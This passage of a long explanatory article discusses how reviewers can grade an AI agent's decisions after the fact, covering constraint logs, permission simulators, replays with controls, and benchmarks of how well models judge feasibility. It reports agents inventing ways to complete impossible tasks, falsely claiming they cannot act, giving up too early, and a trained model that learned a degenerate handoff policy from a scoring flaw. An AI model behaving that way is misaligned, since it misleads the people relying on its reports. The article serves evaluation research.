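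Difficulty also does not rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A reviewer who reads a success rate off the standard curve may therefore be wrong even about an ordinary software task.

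Newer measurements are higher but have the same problem. METR updated its chart in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did much worse on the work in the update that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

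Success on real work inside AI companies is lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve the company's models. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well can be much faster.

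Customer service is even less like METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that few of those tasks involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes, and that none involves working with other agents. The late-gift agent, by contrast, is limited to 12 tool calls, can send the wrong parcel and may need a supervisor. The best evidence about an option is the same agent's record on the same kind of step, such as how many of its last 200 substitute orders went through. If no such record exists, a general time horizon can be used instead, but it is weak evidence.

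Using the agent's own success rate gives a weaker model an easier list of alternatives to be graded against. This is right for grading its choice, since a model that would probably botch the repair should hand it over. But the grade is the wrong way to decide which model is more useful, because a weaker model that hands over the repairs it would probably botch can have a shortfall of zero and still leave the program broken more often than a stronger model that sometimes chooses badly.

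### Options the agent never thought of

The agent that gave the $50 credit may never have considered asking the supervisor, but that doesn't make asking infeasible. If it did, the reference set would contain only options the agent had thought of, and an agent that thought only of the credit would have a shortfall of zero. Graders couldn't fault an agent for overlooking a better option, and agents would get better grades by considering fewer options.

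This case differs from Maisy's safe, even though the agent and Maisy both lacked an idea that would have helped. Telling Maisy to dial 448-961-5237 would give her a fact that she couldn't have worked out. Telling the agent to ask its supervisor would give it no new fact about the world. It already knew that it had a supervisor and how to send a message, and it only had to put the two together.

But some options are hard to find even when the agent has all the facts. A reviewer with a whole afternoon may spot a sequence of tool calls that no agent would find in 15 minutes. To grade fairly, the reviewer has to judge separately whether the agent could have taken an option and whether it should have found it.

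Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* offers a standard for agents that can't consider everything. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program that does best on average out of all the programs its machine can run, whereas a perfectly rational agent would always take the best action, however much computation it needed to find it. The standard accounts for thinking time because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A bounded-optimal agent will sometimes miss a good option because a search thorough enough to find it would make the agent do worse on average. Russell and Subramanian prove that some simple designs meet this standard. Nobody can calculate the best possible program for a large language model, but a grader can apply the same principle by counting the search for an option against the agent's time and budget.

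Suppose the agent needs three minutes to think of its alternatives. If it then asks the supervisor, the answer arrives after 13 minutes, too late to send the substitute if the answer is no. As before, that lowers F from 75 to 60. For E, the agent sets aside four minutes for the substitute, which leaves eight for checking stores. It can check six of the 20, so E is worth 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 65 = 71. E is now the best entry. The agent is still at fault, but the shortfall falls from 35 to 31 because thinking used up some of its time.

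The reviewer should test how much thought an option takes rather than guess. One way is to put the same model back in the same situation many times, without the reviewer's suggestion, and record how often it proposes the option and how long it takes to do so. For example, if the option is to ask the supervisor and the model does this in 18 of 50 runs, the option was plainly within reach.

A count of zero is harder to interpret. If the chance of proposing an option is *p* in each run, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 5%, 20 runs will all miss the option 36% of the time, and it takes about 60 runs to bring that below 5%. METR runs each task six times, and six runs would miss an option with a 10% chance of being proposed in each run more than half the time. An option that turns up once in 100 runs is one the model can propose, but that hardly shows that the agent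 should have found it in its one attempt. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that repeated runs can separate what a model does reliably from what it never does, but they measure success at a set task, not whether a model proposes an option.

A model may also fail to propose an option out of habit. Pochampally's models, for example, asked for permission less often when acting than when judging. A reviewer who only watched them act could conclude that they were unable to ask. So the reviewer should also give the model the same information and ask it to list what it could do. If "ask the supervisor" appears on that list but never in the model's actions, the model has a bad habit, and the grade should reflect that.

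If an option appears in neither the runs nor the lists, even with as much time as the agent had, the reviewer can drop it, treating it like a task that the model always fails. Asking a supervisor is an ordinary step, so it is unlikely to be dropped this way. If the model thinks of it within the one spare minute that F leaves, F keeps its value of 75 and the shortfall stays at 35.

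## How can a proposed alternative be checked after the fact?

Reviewers often grade a decision days or weeks after the agent made it. By then the retailer may have raised the refund limit, sold the substitute and hired more supervisors, so trying an alternative today won't show whether it was feasible at the time. The reviewer first has to find out which limits applied when the agent decided and compare each alternative with them on paper. If doubt remains, the reviewer can sometimes restore the old situation and run the alternative.

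### The constraint record

The *constraint record* is the evidence of which limits applied when the agent chose. In the late-gift example, it covers the agent's tools, permissions and instructions, its *context* (all the text available to the model at that point), the calls and money it had left, the courier's cut-off time, and any systems that were down.

A detailed log of the run contains much of the information needed to check an alternative. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in a task. The system writes a log entry each time the agent calls its language model or uses a tool. A model entry contains the messages sent to the model, descriptions of the available tools, the model's response and the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). A tool entry contains the tool's name, inputs, result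 and any error. Both kinds of entry include how long the call took.

With a log like this, the reviewer can read the tools, instructions and context from the model entry for the decision. An earlier entry may be misleading, because software can add tools, remove them or shorten old messages between calls. The reviewer can also count the tool entries to find the number of calls used, and work out the cost of running the model from the token counts.

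| Limit | Where to look | What the agent's log can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tool descriptions sent to the model | Whether each tool worked |
| Permissions | Settings of the payment, ordering and other systems | The version in force that day |
| Instructions and context | Messages sent to the model | Nothing, if it stores them in full |
| Calls and money left | Counts of past calls, bills | Spending by other agents on a shared budget |
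| Deadlines | The order, the courier's timetable | A cut-off that nobody told the agent about |
| Outages | Error messages, the service's own history | Failures of services the agent never called |

Permissions are easy to miss because they are usually stored separately from the tool descriptions. A refund tool's description explains how to request a refund, but the payment system's settings determine whether a $300 refund is allowed. If the retailer doesn't keep old versions of those settings, the reviewer may know today's limit but not the limit on the day the agent made its decision.

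Some events leave no clear trace in the agent's log. Zhuang and colleagues kept a separate list of every time a person stepped in during their experiments. In all four cases, a command was waiting for keyboard input that would never come. Someone stopped the command, and the researchers reran the task. Without that list, a reviewer could easily mistake a stalled command for a slow agent.

A guardrail can also block actions that the tools and permissions would allow. In one test in the same paper, a second AI model reviewed each action before the agent carried it out and blocked those it judged unsafe. It also blocked any action for which it failed to give a readable answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 34% of the tasks with this reviewer and 62% without it. For an agent working under such a guardrail, the constraint record should include everything the guardrail blocked. If the agent never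 tried the proposed alternative, the evaluator can submit it to the same guardrail to see whether it is blocked.

### When the agent says it couldn't

Suppose the late-gift agent wrote "I have no way to contact a supervisor." This is a reason to check whether the agent had that limit, but it doesn't establish that it did. A language model can write that sentence without having tried to contact anyone, and like Hedden's hiker, it can be wrong about what it is able to do. Also, if graders removed every option that an agent claimed not to have, training the agent on those grades would reward it for making such claims.

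To rule out "ask a supervisor" as an alternative, the reviewer should look for evidence that the agent didn't write itself, such as an error from a failed message, a rule against messaging in its instructions, or a model entry that lists no messaging tool. If the agent had a messaging tool, no rule against using it and no failed attempt, the reviewer should keep "ask a supervisor" as an alternative.

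A false claim can still be reasonable. If the agent's instructions wrongly said that no supervisor was on duty, the agent could still have sent the message, but it had good reason to expect no reply. The option then stays on the list with a low value.

### Checks that run nothing

The quickest check is whether the agent could have submitted the proposed action. Each tool's description lists its inputs, so a program can test whether a proposed call names a real tool and fills in the required inputs correctly. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this check when testing how well AI models diagnose other agents' failures. A proposed correction that names an unknown tool or a step outside the run scores zero.

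A correctly written call can still fail. Canale and Soulis use a simulated online retailer in which the refund tool applies only to orders that have shipped or been delivered, while a separate tool cancels pending ones. There, a correctly formatted call for a $50 refund on the late gift would fail because the refund tool doesn't apply to that kind of order. The reviewer therefore has to check the call against both the tool's description and the state of the order. The agent must also have known the inputs or been able to look them up, for the reasons given in Maisy's case.

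Some platforms provide a simulator for checking permissions. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* documents the one for IAM, the system that controls who can do what on Amazon's cloud platform. The user picks an identity, such as the account an agent runs under, and an action, such as deleting a storage bucket. The simulator applies the relevant policies without sending a real request and returns "allowed" or "denied". It normally also identifies the policy responsible, which gives the reviewer a specific reason for dropping an alternative.

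The simulator has two modes. The first tests the policies currently attached to an identity, which may have changed since the agent acted. The second tests policies the user pastes in, so a reviewer with a saved copy of the old policies should use the second mode.

The simulator can wrongly allow or deny an action. Many policies depend on conditions, such as the date or the region of the request, and the simulator denies an action if the value supplied doesn't meet the condition. It fills in some facts about the identity automatically, but the user has to supply the rest. If the reviewer enters today's date for a permission that expired last week, the simulator will deny something the agent could have done. AWS's *SimulateCustomPolicy*, the reference page for running the simulator from a program, points to a command that lists the values a set of policies needs. The reviewer can use that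 list to see which facts to look for in the constraint record.

The simulator can also make the opposite error. It doesn't support resource control policies, a type of organisation-wide restriction, so it may report that a request is allowed when the live system would refuse it. AWS recommends checking the results against the live environment, but a reviewer can't do that if the environment has since changed. Even a correct "allowed" result shows only that the request was permitted. The simulator never contacts the service, so it can't show whether the service was working or would have produced the desired result.

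Some systems offer a *dry run* instead, in which the real service checks a request but stops before making any change. This can catch problems that a simulator misses, but it tests the service as it is now. If the retailer raised the refund limit to $500 last week, a dry run of the $300 refund will succeed today. A dry run is more useful if the agent's software performs it at the decision point and saves the result.

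Finally, the reviewer adds up the calls, money and time that each plan needs, including its fallbacks. Logged durations are better than guesses here. Alternative E, which checks eight stores and then falls back on the substitute, takes 8 × 75 seconds plus four minutes, or 14 minutes in total. But if the log shows that a store check can take 90 seconds, the same plan could take 16 minutes and miss the cut-off. The reviewer shouldn't drop E for that reason. Seven checks at 90 seconds each, plus four minutes for the substitute, take 14.5 minutes. The chance of finding the gift falls from 40% to 35%, and E's value falls from 73 to

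0.35 × 85 + 0.65 × 65 = 72

The reviewer can check alternatives from the highest value down and stop at the first feasible one, because the shortfall depends only on the best feasible alternative. For the late gift, the reviewer rejects B (90), rewords E (85) and moves it down to 73, and rejects C (80) and D (78). F, asking the supervisor, is next at 75 and passes, so the reviewer doesn't need to check whether the agent could have issued the full refund (60).

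This shortcut works only if the values are roughly right. If F were actually worth 70, the revised E would be the best entry and would need checking too.

### Replay: running the alternative

Checking an alternative on paper can miss obstacles that nobody wrote down, and it doesn't show how well the alternative would have worked. An evaluator can instead *replay* the decision by restoring the state at the decision point and running a different action from there.

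Liu and colleagues collected their ToolSandbox data in this way, to train SURE-Act, a small model that advises an agent on which kind of action to take next. At each decision point, they followed the same steps:

1. They made a separate copy of the saved state for each legal kind of action.
2. In each copy, they forced the agent to take that kind of action for one turn. To force a search, for example, they offered only search tools and required the agent to use one.
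3. They removed the restriction and let the same model finish the task.
4. They recorded whether the task succeeded, how much the interactions cost, and whether the agent made an irreversible change without the required authorisation.

This gave 3,115 outcomes from the 1,036 decision points. Only 218 of them were irreversible changes, so the data provide the least evidence about the kind of action that is hardest to test in real life. The procedure also forces only the kind of action, and the model fills in the details. If the forced search fails, the agent may have searched for the wrong thing, and a better search may still have been feasible.

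Liu and colleagues ran each action once. When they repeated the whole procedure three times, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points they could compare (48%). This happened even though they used a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most likely next word each time and should make repeated runs very similar. The averages were much steadier, and the same kind of action did best overall every time. Single runs can therefore show which kinds of action tend to work, but they are a poor basis for grading one decision.

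Single runs are especially poor for calculating a shortfall, because the formula uses the highest result. Suppose the agent's choice and five alternatives would each succeed half the time, so the true shortfall is zero. If an evaluator runs each alternative once, at least one of the five will succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). If the agent's own attempt fails, the evaluator will almost certainly grade its choice as a bad one.

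Liu and colleagues also describe a replay that went wrong on a second set of tasks, in retail and airline customer service. To save money, they stopped each run after a fixed number of turns, but the scoring program gave zero to any run that hadn't ended naturally. Handing the case to a human was the only action that ended a run naturally, so it was the only one that could score above zero. The model they trained on these scores chose to hand over the case in all 6,771 test decisions. They concluded that this result reflected their cut-off and was not evidence of which actions were good. An evaluator should therefore check why each replay ended before counting it as a failure.

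### Adding a control

Even repeated runs can be misleading, because an agent that failed once might succeed on a second try without any change. Canale and Soulis add a control to account for this, like the placebo in a drug trial.

Their test begins with a run in which an agent failed a task, such as working out the compensation owed for a late delivery. Another model, the *diagnoser*, reads the whole run, learns that it failed, and proposes one replacement action at one step. Canale and Soulis restore the state just before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's *original* action, again with five new continuations. The diagnoser's score is

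repair score = (success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the original action)

The second term matters because repeating the agent's original action at randomly chosen steps succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations. Without this control, a diagnoser that changed nothing would appear to have repaired more than a quarter of the failures.

Canale and Soulis also chose failures that the agent was unlikely to fix just by trying again. The agent had to fail at least two of three new attempts at the task, and it could succeed in at most one of five restarts from an early point in the failed run. They called this second test calibration, and 62 failures passed it. Of the 13 diagnosers, xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair score, 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), but no diagnoser was reliably better than any other. Five of the 62 failures were never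 repaired by any model in any continuation.

In one of the failed runs, an agent had issued a series of refunds but hadn't sent the customer an adequate email. Nine diagnosers proposed a corrected email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations, compared with one of five after the original email. Another diagnoser proposed a different refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five when it repeated its original refund. If the payment system accepted the new refund, that alternative was feasible but worse than the original. A reference set should keep such an option and give it a low value.

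Both methods change one action and then let the agent continue on its own. This is a good way to find out what the change would have led to, but it doesn't test a whole plan. If the late-gift agent checks the first store and then forgets about the others, the replay reveals a weakness in the agent, but not whether alternative E was feasible. To test feasibility alone, an evaluator can script every step of the plan and see whether the restored systems accept each one in time.

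### What a successful replay proves

If every step of an alternative runs from the restored state, the evaluator has shown that the alternative was feasible. One successful run is enough to show this, even if many other attempts fail, but the alternative's value still depends on how often it works.

The replay has to impose the same limits as the original situation. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time, steps or tokens in their tests, which is reasonable for comparing ways of recovering from mistakes. But if the late-gift agent sent the substitute in a replay without a time limit, the replay would show only that the ordering system accepted the order. The evaluator would still have to add up the minutes and compare them with the courier's cut-off. The evaluator would also have to check any refund limit that exists only in the agent's instructions, because the restored payment system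 will accept a refund that breaks it.

A successful replay also doesn't show that the agent had any reason to take those steps. The diagnosers in *ReplayRCA* had read the whole run and knew it ended badly, but the agent didn't have that information when it acted. In some of the late-delivery tasks, for example, the agent has to read an internal memo that changes the promised delivery dates because of a strike, and the memo's title gives no hint that it matters. A diagnoser that has seen the agent calculate the wrong refunds has a strong reason to suggest opening the memo. The agent could have opened it, but whether it should have depends on how many other documents there were and how much time it had.

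Canale and Soulis delete or shorten any free text in the replacement action so that the diagnoser can't use it to send advice, but the action itself can also carry information. If the diagnoser replaces a refund of €10 with one of €12.26, it has done the calculation for the agent. The agent could have typed any amount, so the €12.26 refund was feasible in the same way that dialling the right combination was feasible for Maisy.

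The reviewer can often replace an answer like this with a step that would have led to it, such as rereading the refund policy. The results suggest that this would not be much less effective than redoing the faulty step directly. Replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped averaged a repair score of 41.1 points, compared with 46.5 for those that redid the faulty step. The comparison is only rough because the two groups dealt with different failures.

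Information can also leak through the agent's memory. Zhuang and colleagues' system gives the agent notes on its failed attempts when it goes back to an earlier point. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks with the notes and 51.2% without them, with everything else kept the same. The notes help an agent finish a job, but a reviewer has to leave them out because the agent at the decision point hadn't yet made the mistakes they describe.

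### What a failed replay proves

A failed replay proves less than a successful one. An option that works 30% of the time will fail five times in a row with a probability of

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so about one such option in six would look impossible after five runs. It takes nine runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Dismissing an unreliable alternative can considerably understate its value. Suppose an alternative is worth 90 if it works and 65 if it doesn't. At a 30% success rate, its expected value is 72.5, but a reviewer who saw it fail five times and concluded that it never works would value it at 65.

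More runs won't show whether an option was feasible if the agent keeps failing for an unrelated reason. Zhuang and colleagues tested several models and methods on 82 engineering tasks. On up to three of the tasks, every model and method failed, but all 82 came with a script that completed the task without going back or retrying. Anyone who judged feasibility by the agents' failures would have called those tasks impossible. Zhuang and colleagues also ran each of their main combinations of task, model and method three times, and in 25.3% of cases the three runs didn't all end the same way.

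Similarly, no model repaired five of the failures in *ReplayRCA*. Canale and Soulis have a program that can complete every task they generate, so a successful sequence of steps existed at the start of each one. The program is given the required result, though, so its success doesn't show that an agent could have worked out what to do. The models most likely failed because some runs contained several separate mistakes, which a single action couldn't correct. The average repair score was 73.5 points when the only problems were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, but 13.4 when there were three or more kinds of error.

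Changing only one step can also make a good alternative look bad. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, remove steps from successful runs to find out which ones the agent needed. They describe an agent that goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The trip to the bathroom was unnecessary, but if a reviewer removes only the return to the cabinet, the agent will be in the wrong room and the replay will fail. The shorter plan works only if the reviewer removes both the trip to the bathroom and the return.

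A failure is much stronger evidence that an alternative was infeasible if the system explicitly rejects a step. ALFWorld, a simulated household that Wen and colleagues use, reports whether each action was possible, so they can tell an action that the environment rejected from one that ran but didn't help. If the restored payment system rejects the $300 refund because it exceeds the agent's limit, one run is enough to drop the full refund as an alternative. If the agent orders the substitute and the gift arrives late for no obvious reason, the reviewer has learned something about the option's value but little about whether it was feasible.

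As with paper checks, the reviewer should drop an entry after failed replays only if a named limit stopped it. Otherwise, the reviewer should keep the entry and account for the failures in its value.

### When the past can't be restored

There are two main ways to restore an earlier state. Canale and Soulis start from the beginning and repeat every action up to the chosen step. Their simulated retailer always responds to the same actions in the same way, and their program checks that every response matches the original exactly before changing anything. This wouldn't work with a real shop, where repeating the run would send every refund and email a second time.

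Zhuang and colleagues save snapshots instead. Each time the agent calls its language model, their system records the agent's context and any changes to the files in its workspace. To go back, it reverses later edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones. It takes the earlier messages and tool results from the log without running the tools again, so an email that the agent sent before the snapshot doesn't go out twice.

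Restoring only part of the state isn't enough. The success rate fell from 87.8% to 43.9% when Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not the files, and to 65.9% when they restored the files but not the context. Leaving the context in place would also cause a problem for a reviewer, because the agent would remember how its first choice turned out.

Their system can't undo anything outside the workspace, including network requests, calls to other services, and the state of programs running elsewhere. It suits software engineering, where much of the work is editing files. For the late gift, it could restore the agent's notes and conversation, but not the courier's cut-off, the stock in each store or the supervisor on duty that afternoon.

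An evaluator can sometimes build stand-ins for the missing parts. A copy of the ordering system, loaded with that day's stock, would show whether the system would have accepted an order for the substitute. A simulated supervisor can show that the agent had a working way to ask and enough time to use the answer, but it can't show how likely a real supervisor was to approve. If the evaluator programs it to say yes 40% of the time, the approval rate in the replay will only reflect that setting. The evaluator has to estimate the real rate from records of how supervisors responded to similar requests.

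The original model may also be unavailable. Canale and Soulis note that companies change the models they offer online, while anyone can keep a fixed copy of a model whose developer has released its files. If the retailer's agent has been updated since the decision, a replay can still show that the ordering system would have accepted the steps, but it is weaker evidence of what the original agent would have done next.

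Replays also take a lot of computing power. Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations with small models as the agents, and they estimate that a leading model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power per correction. It makes sense to save replays for entries that could change the grade and that paper checks can't settle.

Ordinary records may show that an alternative was feasible without a replay. Suppose another copy of the agent, with the same tools and permissions, successfully ordered the same substitute ten minutes later. That shows that the ordering system was working and the item was in stock. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the first agent had enough time and tool calls left. If there is no such record and no way to restore the system, a person or a language model will have to judge feasibility from the constraint record alone.

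## How well do language models judge what an agent can do?

A language model can read a constraint record in seconds and judge whether an agent could have taken a proposed alternative, but the evidence on how often it would be right is mostly indirect. Researchers have usually tested whether agents notice that their own task is impossible, or whether models can work out which actions are possible in a planning puzzle. A grader instead looks back at a decision and judges whether one alternative was possible.

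### Removing the tools a task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built a large set of impossible tasks with a method they call FeasiGen:

1. They collected tasks from four existing test sets in which the agent has a fixed list of tools: BFCL, StableToolBench, API-Bank and τ-bench.
2. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt the tasks, and kept the successful runs.
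3. They found the tools that appeared in every successful run of a task.
4. They removed those tools from the list.

This turned 1,036 of the 2,327 original tasks into ones that should be impossible. Two people experienced in building agents then checked 283 of them for any remaining tool that could do the job. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible.

In eight of the other 15, a tool that did the same job was still on the list. For example, FeasiGen removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. In two more, the user's message already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The checkers gave no clear reason for the remaining five.

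A tool that every known solution uses may still be replaceable. A reviewer who sees that three other agents all used a booking tool to send late gifts might wrongly drop alternative F (asking the supervisor) along with B. This mistake is probably more common in real work than in FeasiGen, where a fixed list of tools leaves few substitutes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can find new tools may work around the removal of a tool.

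Nine models received the impossible tasks, with instructions to check first whether the available tools were sufficient and to reply "STOP" if they weren't. The table shows how often each model failed to stop, and how often it completed the original, solvable tasks. The averages weight each test set equally.

| Model | Carried on with impossible tasks, average | Carried on, τ-bench only | Completed original tasks, average |
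|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 78.5% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 86.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 91.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% | 57.9% |

τ-bench simulates customer service for shops and airlines, so it is the closest of the four to the late gift. Seven of the nine models carried on with at least two-thirds of its impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its longer chains of tool calls and its conversations over several turns make a missing tool harder to notice. A grader with the same weakness would wrongly keep alternatives like B, which need a tool the agent didn't have.

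But the rates in the table probably overstate how often models misjudge feasibility, because a model can carry on for other reasons. Cheng and colleagues read 100 cases and found that in 91 the model gave a final answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised answers, since the original tasks are public. A model that answers from memory has failed to follow the instruction to stop, but it may still have correctly judged that the tool was missing.

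It is unclear how many of those answers were right. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 impossible tasks, but they also report that it failed to stop on 223, and the two counts match for every other model. They also report the cost of attempts that ended in failure, so the 223 probably includes failures.

### Reasoning and planning first

Reasoning at length before answering helped two of the three Qwen models that Cheng and colleagues compared. The rate of carrying on fell from 75.7% to 61.1% for the 35B model and from 72.4% to 57.8% for the 122B model. For the largest model it rose from 40.0% to 44.7%, almost entirely because of StableToolBench. With reasoning, that model tended to suggest outside services the user could try, whereas without reasoning it just said it had no suitable tool. A model that suggests an outside service may well have noticed the missing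 tool, so part of the rise could come from the wording of its replies.

Dividing the work between two models had a much larger effect. A *planner* works out what the task requires, and then an *executor* calls the tools. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but the rate fell to 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor. With GPT-5.5 as the executor, the rate ranged from 4.1% to 19.6% depending on the planner, while changing the executor never moved it by more than five percentage points.

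Cheng and colleagues think planning helps because the planner has to identify the necessary tools before anyone uses one. A grader could likewise name the tool and permission that each step of an alternative requires, and a program could then compare these with the constraint record.

However, they ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would have had a perfect score of 0%. The result doesn't show whether planning improves a model's judgment or only makes it more likely to reject tasks. A grader that rejects too readily will drop feasible alternatives.

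### Inventing a way to finish

Some agents respond to an impossible task by making something up. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) saved agents' situations at points where this was likely and had a range of models choose the next action. In one group of situations, the user had asked for something impossible. For example, an agent based on GPT-4o had to sort a list by a column called "Company eye", which didn't exist. It could have reported that the task was impossible, but it selected a column called "Company" instead. Another agent clicked a button that it assumed was the missing one. A third skipped the impossible part of an order for laptops and tried to submit the rest.

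The models acted as if the goal were achievable in 35% to 65% of these situations. The rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 59% for GPT-4o. These results show that models can overlook a plainly visible limit, because Zhang and colleagues kept only situations in which the agent could see enough to recognise the problem. The figures don't measure how often agents invent things in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose situations that tend to cause such mistakes. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are older than most of those in FeasiGen.

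A grader that made this mistake would keep alternatives that the agent could not carry out. For example, if the late-gift agent had a tool for tracking courier deliveries, the grader might assume that the tool could book them.

*MIRAGE-Bench* also used a language model as a judge, which is closer to what a grader does. OpenAI's o4-mini scored each response as faithful, incomplete or invented. On a sample of 160 responses, it agreed with human scores 76% of the time, and two other models did about as well. But for the impossible tasks, the judge was told in its instructions that the goal was unachievable. It only had to decide how the agent had dealt with this, so its agreement with people is weak evidence that it could have detected the impossibility itself.

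### Feasible tasks declared impossible

The opposite error, stopping on a task the model could have completed, has received much less attention. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often it happened. In their table, the two models that were best at stopping, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the fewest solvable tasks. They may have given up on tasks they could have done, or tried and failed.

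The instructions in FeasiGen also encourage giving up. They forbid the model from using its own knowledge in place of a missing tool or trying workarounds with unrelated tools. These restrictions make the test easier to score, but they would be bad rules for a grader, because the best alternative on the late-gift list, asking the supervisor, is also a workaround.

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that gave up too early. It had to send a presentation to a colleague through a chat program, and after several failed attempts it told the user to send the file themselves. A grader that believed the agent couldn't send the file would wrongly drop that alternative. Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate rate for this kind of mistake because they count it together with inventions.

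### Possible now and reachable later

Planning puzzles allow a more exact test, because a computer can calculate the right answers. Each action in a puzzle has preconditions, and it is *applicable* if they all hold now. A fact is *reachable* if some sequence of actions could make it true. In the late-gift case, "message the supervisor" is applicable, and "the substitute is with the courier" is reachable in a few steps.

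*ACPBench* (2024) tested language models on both ideas with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. On the yes-or-no questions in one part of the test, where guessing would score about 50%, a small model, Llama 3 8B, scored 71.6% on applicability and 54% on reachability.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) made models write out the answers. The best model listed all the applicable actions correctly only 44% of the time. A single missing or invented action made the whole list wrong, and partial credit for incomplete lists raised the best model's score to 57%. The best score was 68% for naming a fact that could never become true and 13% for naming an action that could never become applicable. A grader that used a model to list an agent's options could therefore miss feasible alternatives and include infeasible ones.

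*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models that anyone can download, from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, and compared written answers with yes-or-no answers. The table gives average scores.

| Subject of the question | Written answer | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that are possible now | 15.5% | 81.7% |
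| Facts that can or can't become true | 29.1% | 75.2% |
| Actions that can or can't become possible | 2.9% | 62.5% |
| Whether, or where, a plan fails | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The yes-or-no column is more relevant to grading, because a grader is given the alternative and doesn't have to think of it. Even so, 62.5% isn't far above guessing. In another of their tests, Qwen models of various sizes were right only half the time when judging whether a proposed answer was valid, so models can judge poorly even when they have a specific answer to assess.

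Huang and colleagues found that two separate abilities explain most of the results. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first, judging what is possible now and what each step changes, but hardly improved the second, judging what is reachable. When Qwen3.5-27B reasoned step by step, it found the first impossible step in a plan 93.1% of the time but named an unreachable fact only 56.9% of the time.

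This supports giving a grader a witness to check. It is better to ask a language model "Could the agent have checked the stock, placed the order and told the customer?" than "Could the agent have got a present there on time?" Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the largest commercial models, which they didn't test, might do better.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's multiple-choice scores on applicability for six kinds of puzzle, ranging from 40% for planetary rovers to 100% for swapping objects. A method that has the model work out the effect of each action raised the rover score to 90%. All the scores are multiples of ten, so there were probably only about ten questions for each kind of puzzle. Still, a grader's good results on one kind of decision, such as refunds, are weak evidence that it will do well on another, such as deliveries.

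### How much the record helps

A grader has the constraint record, which ought to make its job easier. Huang and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this. They gave models different kinds of evidence about which facts were reachable:

- With the complete, correct evidence, Qwen3.5-27B's score on reachability rose to 70%, from 56.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.
- With only part of the evidence, it did worse than with none.
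- With false evidence that supported a wrong answer, its score fell by 22.8 points.
- Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

Even with complete evidence that made the answer nearly obvious, the model was wrong 30% of the time. The result for partial evidence is more worrying, because real constraint records are often incomplete. The grader should therefore be told which parts of the record are missing, so that it can answer "unclear" when a missing part matters. These studies did not test whether such a warning helps.

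Huang and colleagues also had the model write a program to search each puzzle. This lowered its score on reachability to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the puzzle wrongly. The program's search was correct in 325 of 1,040 puzzles of all kinds, and the final answer was correct in all 325. The hard part was describing the limits correctly, as it was in Chakraborty and colleagues' formal test. Kokel and colleagues point out that ordinary planning software is a better choice than a language model if someone has already written the limits in a form that a computer can use.

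### Ideas that look good on paper

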